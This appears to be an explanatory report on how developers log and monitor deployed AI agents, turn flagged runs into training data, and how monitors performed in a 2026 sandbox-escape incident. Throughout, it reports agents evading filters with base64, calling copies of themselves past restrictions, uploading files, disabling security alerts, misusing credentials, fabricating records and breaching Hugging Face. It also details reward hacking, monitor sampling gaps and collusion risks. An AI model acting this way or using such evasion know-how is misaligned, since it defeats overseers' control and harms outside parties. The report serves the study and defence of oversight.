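# Monitoring deployed AI agents and using selected trajectories as preference data

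## From an agent's actions to training data

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a shell or a database. The software around the model runs a loop in which the model writes a response, the software carries out any tool call in it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Companies use agents to write code, analyse data and answer customers. Each run leaves a trajectory, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. The trajectory also includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before or between its actions, if the developer keeps that text.

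Developers search trajectories for failures and misconduct, and some then train the agent on what they find. Nobody can read all the records. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, agents' use of tokens (word fragments) grew about fourteenfold between February and August 2026, to nearly five times what people use directly, according to a chart cited in *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026). Developers therefore rely on signals, which are measurable features of a trajectory, such as a repeated tool call or a user's correction, that may mark the run as worth attention. A monitor is a rule, a classifier or another model that reads trajectories and flags some of them. Triage is deciding which trajectories get further review, in what order and by whom. Two measures of a monitor's performance are recall, the share of real problems that it flags, and precision, the share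 of its flags that are real problems.

### A refused refund

In an invented example, a shop runs a customer-service agent. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle she bought twelve days ago, and the shop's policy allows refunds for thirty days. She gives her order number, 0041872. The agent looks up the order, but the lookup tool strips the leading zeros and returns nothing. The agent makes the same call twice more, then tells the customer that her purchase falls outside the refund period. She replies that she bought the kettle twelve days ago and has the confirmation email. The agent apologises and refuses again in nearly the same words.

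The tool has a bug, and the agent relied on an empty result to make a false statement about a date. A good process should find both faults and avoid blaming the agent for the bug.

Zheng and Yang define a step as one request to the model and any execution that results from it. The steps from a user's message through the agent's reply make up a turn, and the turns make up a session. By these definitions, the refund run has two turns. The first has four steps (three lookups and a reply) and the second has one.

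### What the log holds

Many developers record such runs in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common conventions for the records that running software emits. The basic unit is the span, which represents one piece of work. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, start and end times, a status, attributes and the identifier of its parent span. Spans that share a trace identifier form a trace, and the parent identifiers arrange them into a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives a real example from a coding assistant, in which the top span is named `invoke_agent`. Below it are a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each call to a tool.

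The refund run would produce roughly the following spans.

| Span | In the record by default | In the record only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` (two, one for each customer message) | Agent name and conversation identifier where available, model, token counts, duration | System instructions, the customer's messages, the agent's replies |
| `chat` (five, one for each model call) | Model, token counts, reason the model stopped writing | The text that the model read and wrote |
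| `execute_tool` (three) | Tool name, duration, type of error if the call ended in one | The order number that the agent sent, the empty result |

Almost everything that went wrong is in the right-hand column. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because this content is often sensitive and large, and storage costs, regulation or access rules may prevent storing it. Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data jobs, follows this advice. It records token counts, the model, latency and tool names by default, and its *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)* page explains how to turn on message text.

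The default record would show an engineer three quick calls to the same tool, but not whether the agent had repeated itself or looked up three different orders. The span's status would not help either. It can be `Unset`, `Error` or `Ok`, and `Unset`, the default, means that the operation finished without an error. All three lookups finish as `Unset` because the database answered, and so does the wrong refusal, because it caused no software error. Sentry's *AI agent observability* correctly makes a similar point about older monitoring tools, though Sentry sells monitoring software and has an interest in the argument. Those tools may report that a request succeeded in 4.2 seconds when the third of five model calls picked the wrong tool.

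Even after a company opts in, its records may be incomplete, because software can truncate long messages and storage systems have size limits. Google Cloud's *Instrument generative AI applications* warns that its logging service discards data for any entry above 256 KiB and truncates individual fields that are too long. Google Cloud and OpenTelemetry recommend storing the full text separately in such cases, which also lets a company give fewer people access to conversations than to performance figures. The volume of data is large because each request to the model normally repeats the whole conversation so far. Zheng and Yang estimate that a data centre with a million fully used H100 chips would produce about 35 petabytes a day if its operator stored every request naively.

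When a conversation becomes too long for the model's input, many agents replace the older messages with a summary. If the summary omits the thirty-day policy and the agent then breaks it, an investigator needs the original messages to see why. It can also be unclear when a run has ended. Zheng and Yang found sessions on their own service that resumed after hours or days, so a system that ends a record after an hour of inactivity would split some trajectories. If the customer had waited until the next morning to object, her correction might have been stored separately from the mistake.

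OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry gave them their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August, the repository still listed them as in development, with no official release, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Two companies that follow OpenTelemetry may therefore have quite different records of the same kind of run.

### From signals to a decision

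Suppose the shop has opted in and kept the text. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) describes a set of signals that simple rules can compute without calling a model, and several of them would fire on the refund run. The empty results count as execution failures, and the three identical calls count as a loop. The customer's correction counts as misalignment, which here means only that the user and agent do not yet understand each other. The near-duplicate refusals count as stagnation.

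Chen and colleagues put an event in a separate environment class if system constraints or the health of a service mainly explain it, as with an outage, a quota, or a full context window. Otherwise, they class it as execution. They consider environment signals useful for diagnosis but unsuitable for training, since an outage reflects nothing about the quality of the agent's decisions and could teach it a spurious connection. In the kettle example, if the database had been down, it would have made sense to repair the database and leave the agent alone. But the database was working, so the event counts as execution, even though a bug in the lookup tool caused the empty result. This fits the scheme, because Chen and colleagues define a failure signal as one that assigns no blame, and they insist that signals are not quality scores. A reviewer then has to work out what happened in the flagged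 run.

Such rules would miss the mistake if the agent had looked up the order once and refused politely, and the customer had given up. The run would contain no loop or correction, only a single empty result, which simple typing mistakes also often produce. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not surface runs that are fluent, unremarkable and wrong, and they suggest combining the rules with checks on outcomes. For instance, the shop could compare every refusal with the purchase date in its order table.

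In the original example, a reviewer reads the run because the signals placed it near the front of the queue. She concludes that the refund was valid, that the tool mangled the order number, and that the agent should have said it could not find the order. An engineer can then fix the tool, and someone can add to the agent's prompt that an empty lookup is not evidence about a purchase date. The team can also turn the conversation into a test to run before each release, using a stored order whose number begins with zeros and expecting a refund. None of these steps changes the model. To change it, the team can turn the case into a preference pair or use it to design a reward.

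### Preference pairs and rewards

A preference pair consists of two responses or continuations from the same starting point, one of which a reviewer or another judge has marked as better. In the refund run, a natural starting point is the moment after the first empty result. The agent then repeated the identical call, which serves as the worse continuation. The log contains only what the agent did, so a person has to write the better continuation or a model has to generate it. In that continuation, the agent might ask for the email address on the order and search by that. Chen and colleagues propose building pairs from selected trajectories this way but leave the design and evaluation of the whole process to future work.

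Preference training raises the probability of the better continuation relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, does this directly from existing pairs, so the model does not have to attempt any tasks during training.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable before the model tries again. The shop could build a simulated store and give a reward of 1 when the agent leaves the database as the refund policy requires, and 0 otherwise. τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service that Chen and colleagues used for their study, scores runs similarly. A run passes only if the final database exactly matches the correct one and the reply contains the required information.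 A preference pair can identify the step that was at fault, whereas a score for the whole run only shows that the refund conversation went badly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines the two approaches. People compare outputs, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward.

A reward rule also has to hold up against anything the agent may try, including behaviour nobody foresaw, whereas a preference pair only requires a sound judgement about two particular continuations. If the shop rewarded satisfied customers instead of correct refunds, an agent could score well by refunding everyone who asked. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the developer's purpose. Pairs carry a milder form of this risk, since a reviewer who tends to favour apologetic replies will end up with an apologetic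 agent.

### Two purposes and three settings

The shop can use the same records to catch dangerous or unauthorised conduct, as well as to improve its product. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) lists monitoring after deployment as one layer of "defence-in-depth", a strategy in which developers combine several safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage.

The same run can be judged good for one purpose and bad for the other. Suppose that after the third empty result the agent had found an administrator's password in a configuration file, used it to search every customer's account, located the order and paid the refund, and the customer had thanked it. The run would score well on product measures, and a rule that looks for expressions of gratitude might select it as a training example, but a security team would treat it as an incident.

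The purposes also require different coverage. Product teams mostly track rates, and Sentry's list is typical: the shares of runs and tool calls that fail, delays and cost. A modest sample is enough to estimate most of these. Serious misconduct may be very rare, and a sample will probably miss it, so a safety monitor needs high recall over much more of the traffic. It may also need to read whole trajectories. Zheng and Yang cite OpenAI's experience with long-running agents, where a sequence of actions could be unsafe even though each action looked acceptable on its own.

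Monitoring also depends on where the agent runs. In external deployment, customers use the agent, and their privacy limits what the developer may read and keep. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, used a privacy-preserving tool to study millions of interactions in its coding agent and public API. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before its public release. The developer can usually log far more in this setting, and the agent may have access to things worth protecting, such as source code. Much of the public evidence about monitoring comes from internal deployment.

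In training and evaluation runs, the agent works on tasks the developer has set, often in a simulated environment. In training, the results also change the model. Evidence from one setting may not carry over to another. For example, a language model plays the customer in τ-bench, and Chen and colleagues caution that simulated customers may show less satisfaction and walk away less often than real ones.

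### When the agent trains on the signal

Suppose the shop turns its loop signal into a penalty, so that any run with three identical calls earns less reward. The agent may learn to ask for another way to find the order, or it may learn to add a space to the order number on each attempt, which continues the useless behaviour but stops the rule from matching. The number of flags falls either way, so the shop cannot tell from the flags alone which of the two the agent learned. The central difficulty in using monitoring records for training is that a signal that finds problems may stop finding them once the model trains on it. The same applies to monitors that read the chain of thought. Training against their verdicts can remove the incriminating text without changing the behaviour, as has happened in laboratory experiments under some conditions. A developer can still measure the result by keeping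 one monitor's verdicts out of training, as a held-out monitor, but must then leave some known failures out of the training data or find them again by other means.

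## What developers report about the monitors they run

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published accounts of how they monitor AI agents. The detailed parts mostly concern agents inside the company: coding assistants that staff use, models in training, and models under evaluation. All three use AI models to read the trajectories, but they differ in how much traffic they monitor, how soon a monitor reads a trajectory, and what happens after it flags one.

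### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the company expects of its models, such as deceiving people or acting without authorisation. The agents were coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything the agent had seen and done in each run, including its tool calls and chain of thought. In the refund example, the chain of thought might show whether the agent had misread the empty result or had noticed the problem and refused anyway. OpenAI graded the findings by severity and sent the more serious ones to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

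OpenAI claimed that it monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups, so it wasn't a random sample of the traffic. OpenAI was working to include these set-ups in its monitoring.

OpenAI had by then run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of trajectories, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. That is roughly seven alerts a day, few enough for people to look at each one. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke misconduct to test a safeguard. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden aim.

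The monitor caught agents working around restrictions. Some encoded commands in base64, which turns text into characters that a simple filter may not recognise. Others called copies of themselves to get past a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. One agent was asked for the time hundreds of times and began to write replies that resembled a user's instructions, including an order to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys for other machines. OpenAI put this down to extreme confusion, while some readers of the post suspected that the agent was trying to make the requests stop.

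That disagreement affects how to interpret the headline result. If the top level of a severity scale is for scheming, the monitor has to judge an agent's purpose as well as its actions, and the same transcript can be consistent with several purposes. OpenAI itself thought its agents were too eager to get around obstacles to a user's goal, and it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the task.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This is a weak test of recall, because it leaves out misconduct too subtle for either the employees or the monitor to notice. One reader asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher who presented the work replied that an agent would first have to devise such an attack, and that the monitor should catch it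 doing so because the models' reasoning was easy to monitor at the time. They added that red-teaming the monitor was now a high priority.

That reply was less convincing by October, when OpenAI acknowledged that its advanced models, including the flagship GPT-6 Astra, had gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI reported the acknowledgment in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026).

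### Models that monitor their own kind

Another objection to the March system was that OpenAI used its latest model to monitor itself. Developers monitor agents because they do not fully trust them. If the model started to scheme, the copy serving as monitor might deliberately not report it.

The OpenAI researcher accepted the concern and said the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but still favoured the most powerful models as the main monitors. In practice, several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory. The researcher added that the misalignment OpenAI mostly saw was an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. A monitor has little reason to protect such an agent, since the monitor's own task is to find misconduct.

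This reasonably answers the worry about collusion, at least for the behaviour OpenAI had seen so far. It addresses shared blind spots less well. A monitor that reasons much as the agent does may find the agent's excuse for breaking a rule convincing, even without any intent to deceive.

Older models offer some independence, but they may be worse at monitoring and are not necessarily cheaper to run. Small versions of current models are cheap, but developers often make them by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), so they might inherit the large model's faults. A developer could gain more independence by using another company's model, but would then have to show a competitor its source code and research.

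OpenAI later compared monitors that ran on three of its models. Diario TI reports that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those using GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledged that it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol, which explains part of the gap. The result suggests that the choice of model affects detection, but it provides little evidence about collusion because all three models belong to the same family. Anthropic, by contrast, uses monitors that are weaker than the models they watch.

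### Four layers of review

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation that had no misalignment monitor running. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the new system, which covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

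OpenAI's system uses little computing power on most traffic and much more on the few cases that look serious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI describe its four layers, which OpenAI numbers from zero.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. They need little extra computation because the model produces this activity anyway. OpenAI tunes them for high recall and accepts the resulting false alarms. It is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag.

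The random sample works best against problems that recur. If the probes miss a problem that happens once, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If the problem happens in twenty separate runs, the chance of including at least one of them is about 64%. The sample also helps OpenAI estimate how many problems the probes miss. Three real problems in the 5% sample would suggest about sixty in all the unflagged traffic.

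Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes directly to the next layer, as do frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train the company's most advanced models. NDTV Profit reports that this is because the probes are sensitive. Presumably they would flag so much of this traffic that screening it would save little.

Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For frontier training and internal Codex traffic, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window. If it ran only at the end of each turn, an agent could work for hours without a check. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

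If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over at Layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, including the parts that summaries have replaced, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. It can also look up what an evaluation was for, which prevents false alarms about behavior the evaluation called for. For example, a short extract may not show whether an agent attacking a server is carrying out a cybersecurity test or has left the test and attacked someone else's machine.

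OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment because their flags have different uses. The security investigator looks for events that may need intervention, such as an agent that has escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger. For example, an agent that lies about a failed test might be of great interest to a researcher but require no action from a security team.

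Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, system telemetry and information from earlier incidents. An accurate transcript can still be incomplete. For example, an agent might start a script that keeps contacting outside servers after the tool call returns, and only the network log would record those connections. At this layer, the security investigator decides whether to alert a person, while alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to find patterns. For work that does not go through Layer 3, the security investigator at Layer 2 can alert people directly.

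### Alerts and pauses

Where OpenAI has turned on paging for on-duty staff, high-priority security alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also automatically pause the affected work while people investigate.

False alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all work, Diario TI reports, so OpenAI does this only for frontier training. Alerts about other traffic go out during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, which is monitored with paging turned off. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

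Codex therefore gets all three of the more expensive layers, but staff aren't paged about its alerts. In March OpenAI had promised human review within 30 minutes for the more serious cases in its internal coding traffic. Without paging, staff can still work through a queue, but the delay depends on when someone opens it. Human attention is the bottleneck in this part of the system, so more computing power for the monitors would help only if it reduced false alarms.

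OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It also audits current internal traffic and runs red-teaming exercises. In its October post, OpenAI gives no detection rates but reports that the new monitors raised the alarm in time in a replay of the July incident. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that result.

Publishing this much detail carries some risk, because future models may learn from it how their developer monitors them. A reader raised this concern about the coverage figure in March. The OpenAI researcher replied that other labs appeared to be doing worse on monitoring, and that on balance it was more important to make the practice an industry norm. A capable model might assume anyway that someone is monitoring everything.

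### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic describes its monitoring in a risk report of August 2026, with data up to 15 July. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares this account with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At Anthropic, an automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, and a separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but gives no percentages.

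It reviews part of the traffic only by sampling 0.2% of runs. At that rate, a problem would have to occur in about 350 separate runs for the sample to have an even chance of including one. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations were in this part of the traffic.

Google DeepMind's roadmap, dated 18 June 2026, covers both existing systems and plans. It treats agents as potential insider threats, similar to a disloyal employee who already has a password. Its threat model is borrowed from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The roadmap proposes to evaluate monitoring by coverage, ability to detect, and time to respond.

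Google DeepMind reports that a prototype monitor reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks asynchronously, so the agents did not wait for it. The company then based a live monitor of its Gemini Spark agent on the prototype. Most flagged events reflected misunderstandings or excessive zeal, without adversarial intent. OpenAI reported a similar finding in March. The agreement between two companies with different models makes the finding more credible, although each company judged intent itself. John Flynn, a vice-president for security at Google DeepMind, told *Fortune* that part of the plan was already in production, but the company has not specified which part.

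In the table, a dash marks a point on which Diario TI gives no detail.

| | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, data to July 2026 | Google DeepMind, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All training by reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use for models at or above the level of GPT-6 Astra; all internal Codex traffic | Most high-risk internal use, with no percentage; some traffic only by 0.2% sampling | About a million coding tasks in a prototype |
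| Delay | At the end of a turn or at a summary for frontier training and Codex | After the fact | After the fact in the prototype; live for Gemini Spark |
| Inputs | Internal activity, transcript, chain of thought, network logs | Transcript, chain of thought | Chain of thought, among others |
| Power to stop a run | Some critical alerts pause the work | — | — |
| Human review | Usually within 15 minutes where paging is on | Days later, according to the evaluation organisation METR | — |

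The coverage figures are hard to compare because OpenAI lists whole categories of work, Anthropic reports a majority without giving a number, and Google DeepMind gives a count without a total. Google DeepMind's million tasks might be nearly everything its coding agents did in the period or a small part of it.

All three developers rely heavily on the chain of thought and warn that it may become less informative. OpenAI's probes and network logs provide some protection against this, since neither depends on what the agent writes.

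Most of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand, reporting on OpenAI's March system, noted that a faster monitor could eventually allow checks before an action. The agent would then have to wait for each verdict, which would add about 17 minutes to a run of 100 actions if each check took ten seconds. Any false alarm could also halt legitimate work. A developer could limit the delay by checking only risky actions before they happen, such as deleting files or opening a network connection, but it would first need to know which actions are risky.

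In the system card released with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment the primary lever against misaligned behaviour and values monitoring for the broad view it gives of what models do. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's update of 18 November, lists monitoring alongside alignment, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. On this view, a monitor that reads a run ten minutes late can still be useful if a sandbox has contained the agent in the meantime.

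### What alert counts leave open

A low number of alerts can mean that agents behaved well or that monitors missed misconduct. The Astra system card reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within its authorised scope in other evaluations, which supports the view that it behaved better. But Astra also has more control over what its chain of thought reveals, so some of the drop could be due to misconduct that is harder to detect.

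The simulation did give both models the same tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, acknowledges that live traffic is harder to compare because users, tasks and settings change from one model to the next. To avoid this problem, OpenAI takes recorded conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code repository and the recorded tool calls. An agent can then act differently from the original agent and still receive plausible responses.

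However, the simulated answers can contain inconsistencies, and a model that notices them may behave the way it thinks a tester wants. Tests can therefore overstate or understate how well a model behaves in production. OpenAI expected models that often reason about a test's purpose to respect warnings less often in production than in comparable tests, but found that they did so more often. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for ranking models even where they predicted the wrong rates of behavior.

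Real traffic can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI also tracks the number of flags during a training run to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. But *How we measure alignment* points out that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that when a safeguard blocks an agent, nobody sees what it would have done next. Internal use reflects the habits of OpenAI's researchers, so the findings may not hold for customers' agents.

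OpenAI looks for rare failures by giving auditing agents large amounts of computing power to provoke them. These agents alter a task, observe how the model responds and adapt the next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. These results show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the agents searched for the conditions that produce it.

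Public case reports have a similar limit. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, is a voluntary scheme that began with six reports covering the previous six months. Others can examine the evidence in each report, but OpenAI decides which cases to investigate and disclose, so the six reports cannot establish how often misalignment occurs.

Claims about coverage also depend on the software that sends every run to the monitor, and a developer may not know when that software fails. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that outside reviewers found flaws in OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July and had not verified the company's fixes when they published their findings.

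### Agents that customers run

When OpenAI monitors Codex internally, it has both the transcripts and the network logs. With a customer's agent, several firms may each hold part of the record. In the refund example, the model's developer receives the text of each request, a cloud company may host the model, and the shop keeps the order database and the log of the faulty lookup tool. The developer could see that the lookup had returned nothing but could not check the database to learn that the order existed.

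Many companies also insist on zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of their inputs and outputs. Safeguards for these customers have traditionally screened one request at a time, so an attacker can get past them by dividing the work into requests that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's threat reporting, an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

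Anthropic's response is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and pays for the storage. Automated systems search those records for patterns across requests, including signs that an agent has gone beyond what its user intended. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot review the conversations. Anthropic also does not use them to train models or classifiers, so a failure found this way will not become a preference pair at Anthropic.

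The arrangement solves much of the privacy problem but leaves the human reviewer with little to read. The Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the stored records may include both, along with the model's reasoning, but in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. To work out what happened, the shop would need its own logs, which is another reason to opt in to recording message text. The arrangement applies to requests through Anthropic's main programming interface, the Messages API, and does not automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents.

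In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse while protecting customers' conversations from exposure, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). A version of OpenAI's four-layer system also monitors external tool use by models that cross the critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety policy. It covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's Responses API but not its Chat Completions API. The monitor may have less context when a customer has zero data retention.

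External monitoring differs from internal monitoring mainly in who responds. OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged external cases to its own human reviewers. Where automatic intervention is possible, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. This spreads work that OpenAI could hardly do alone, since false alarms already limit paging inside the company. But it also leaves the decision to people who may know much less about how agents fail. If the user is misusing the agent, asking them to review the conversation will not stop them for long.

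Users also help with detection through their reactions. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method in which reasoning models read real conversations and look for signs that the user was not helped, including subtle ones the user may not have been aware of giving. The customer who wrote back about her twelve-day-old kettle gave an obvious one. The method can find failures that no rule anticipated, but it depends on users reacting, and they have little to react to when an agent works alone for hours and then reports success.

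### The cost of reading everything

Monitors use computing hardware that could otherwise go to training models or serving customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath in August 2026 that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. The newsletter thezvi quotes the interview.

How much text a monitor has to process depends partly on how soon the developer wants its verdict. Suppose a run has ten turns and each adds 10,000 tokens. A monitor that reads the finished run once processes 100,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after every turn processes 550,000. Developers can reduce the extra computation by reusing earlier computation or by showing the monitor only recent messages, but with only recent messages it may miss a plan that began much earlier.

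The other part depends on how many runs reach the model reviewer. If OpenAI's probes flagged 2% of traffic, an invented figure, the reviewer would read that 2% and a random 5% of the rest, or about 7% of all traffic. Most of that would be the random sample. OpenAI forgoes this saving for frontier training and internal Codex traffic. The more traffic a developer has, the more it needs cheap screening to make monitoring affordable, and the more its results depend on whether the probes detect kinds of misconduct they weren't trained on.

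## What incidents and outside reviews show about monitoring

Several agents got around their restrictions in 2026, and outside researchers twice spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in a developer's monitoring. These incidents and reviews provide evidence about how well the monitors work that a developer's own description cannot. Almost all the evidence comes from training, evaluations and internal use, so it shows little about agents that customers run.

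### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models must find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models in a sandbox without direct internet access and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where researchers share models and datasets, to look for solutions to the tasks. Most of these agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

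OpenAI had no misalignment monitor running on these evaluations. According to its technical report of 26 August, the company had concentrated such monitoring on the coding agents its staff used and had paid less attention to research runs. OpenAI's claim in March that it monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic could therefore be accurate without covering any of the runs in the attack.

OpenAI did have ordinary security tools, which look for suspicious activity on networks and accounts. They raised the alarm three times.

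| Date | What triggered the alarm | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal research network | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Failure of an internal server that supplied software packages | Found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it, and let evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the same service | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

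An even earlier sign came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

The 27 June decision to let the run continue is the most instructive, because the tool had worked and the responders had correctly identified the source. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like evidence that the test is working. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the message board was.

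A monitor that read the agents' reasoning might have made the difference clearer, since an agent may write that it is looking for the answers instead of solving the task. But the failure was partly in triage, because the monitor's alert would have gone to people with the same expectations about hacking tests.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI had contacted the company on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

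OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It then extended misalignment monitoring to training and evaluation runs and adopted a new rule for the most serious alerts. The people it pages are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also began developing tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and a protocol for who can decide to do so. The rule and the protocol address the mistake of 27 June more directly than better detection does.

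### What the replay can show

OpenAI later ran its expanded monitors on the recorded activity from July. Diario TI reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI says in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* that it believes such an alert would have given staff time to intervene well before the models reached external services.

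The timing is hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems. A lead of just over 30 hours fits better with a breakout on 9 July. By that evening, agents had run code in another company's hosted application and used a stranger's exposed credentials. If OpenAI counted from the 9 July breakout, the alert would have come in time to protect Hugging Face, but probably too late for the others.

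Even with the timing settled, a replay by the developer is weaker evidence than a live detection. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to the incident, so its engineers already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. That knowledge would help even if they never tuned the monitors on this recording, and the next incident may look quite different.

A replay of one incident also doesn't measure false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every run would pass. To interpret the result, an outsider would need to know how many alerts the same settings produce on ordinary hacking evaluations, where most aggressive behaviour is legitimate.

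The replay also ends at the alert, on the assumption that someone would have read the warning, believed it and stopped the run, which did not happen in June.

The recording may also have been fairly easy to monitor, since OpenAI found that the models were highly explicit in their chain of thought when they tried to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning text, so that text might reveal less to a monitor.

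OpenAI could make a replay more demanding by using a version of the monitors finalized before the incident, hiding the recording among thousands of ordinary runs, and letting outsiders choose which incidents to include. The existing replay still rules out one worrying possibility, that the new monitors would have missed the July attack even when switched on.

### A fast detection and two slow ones

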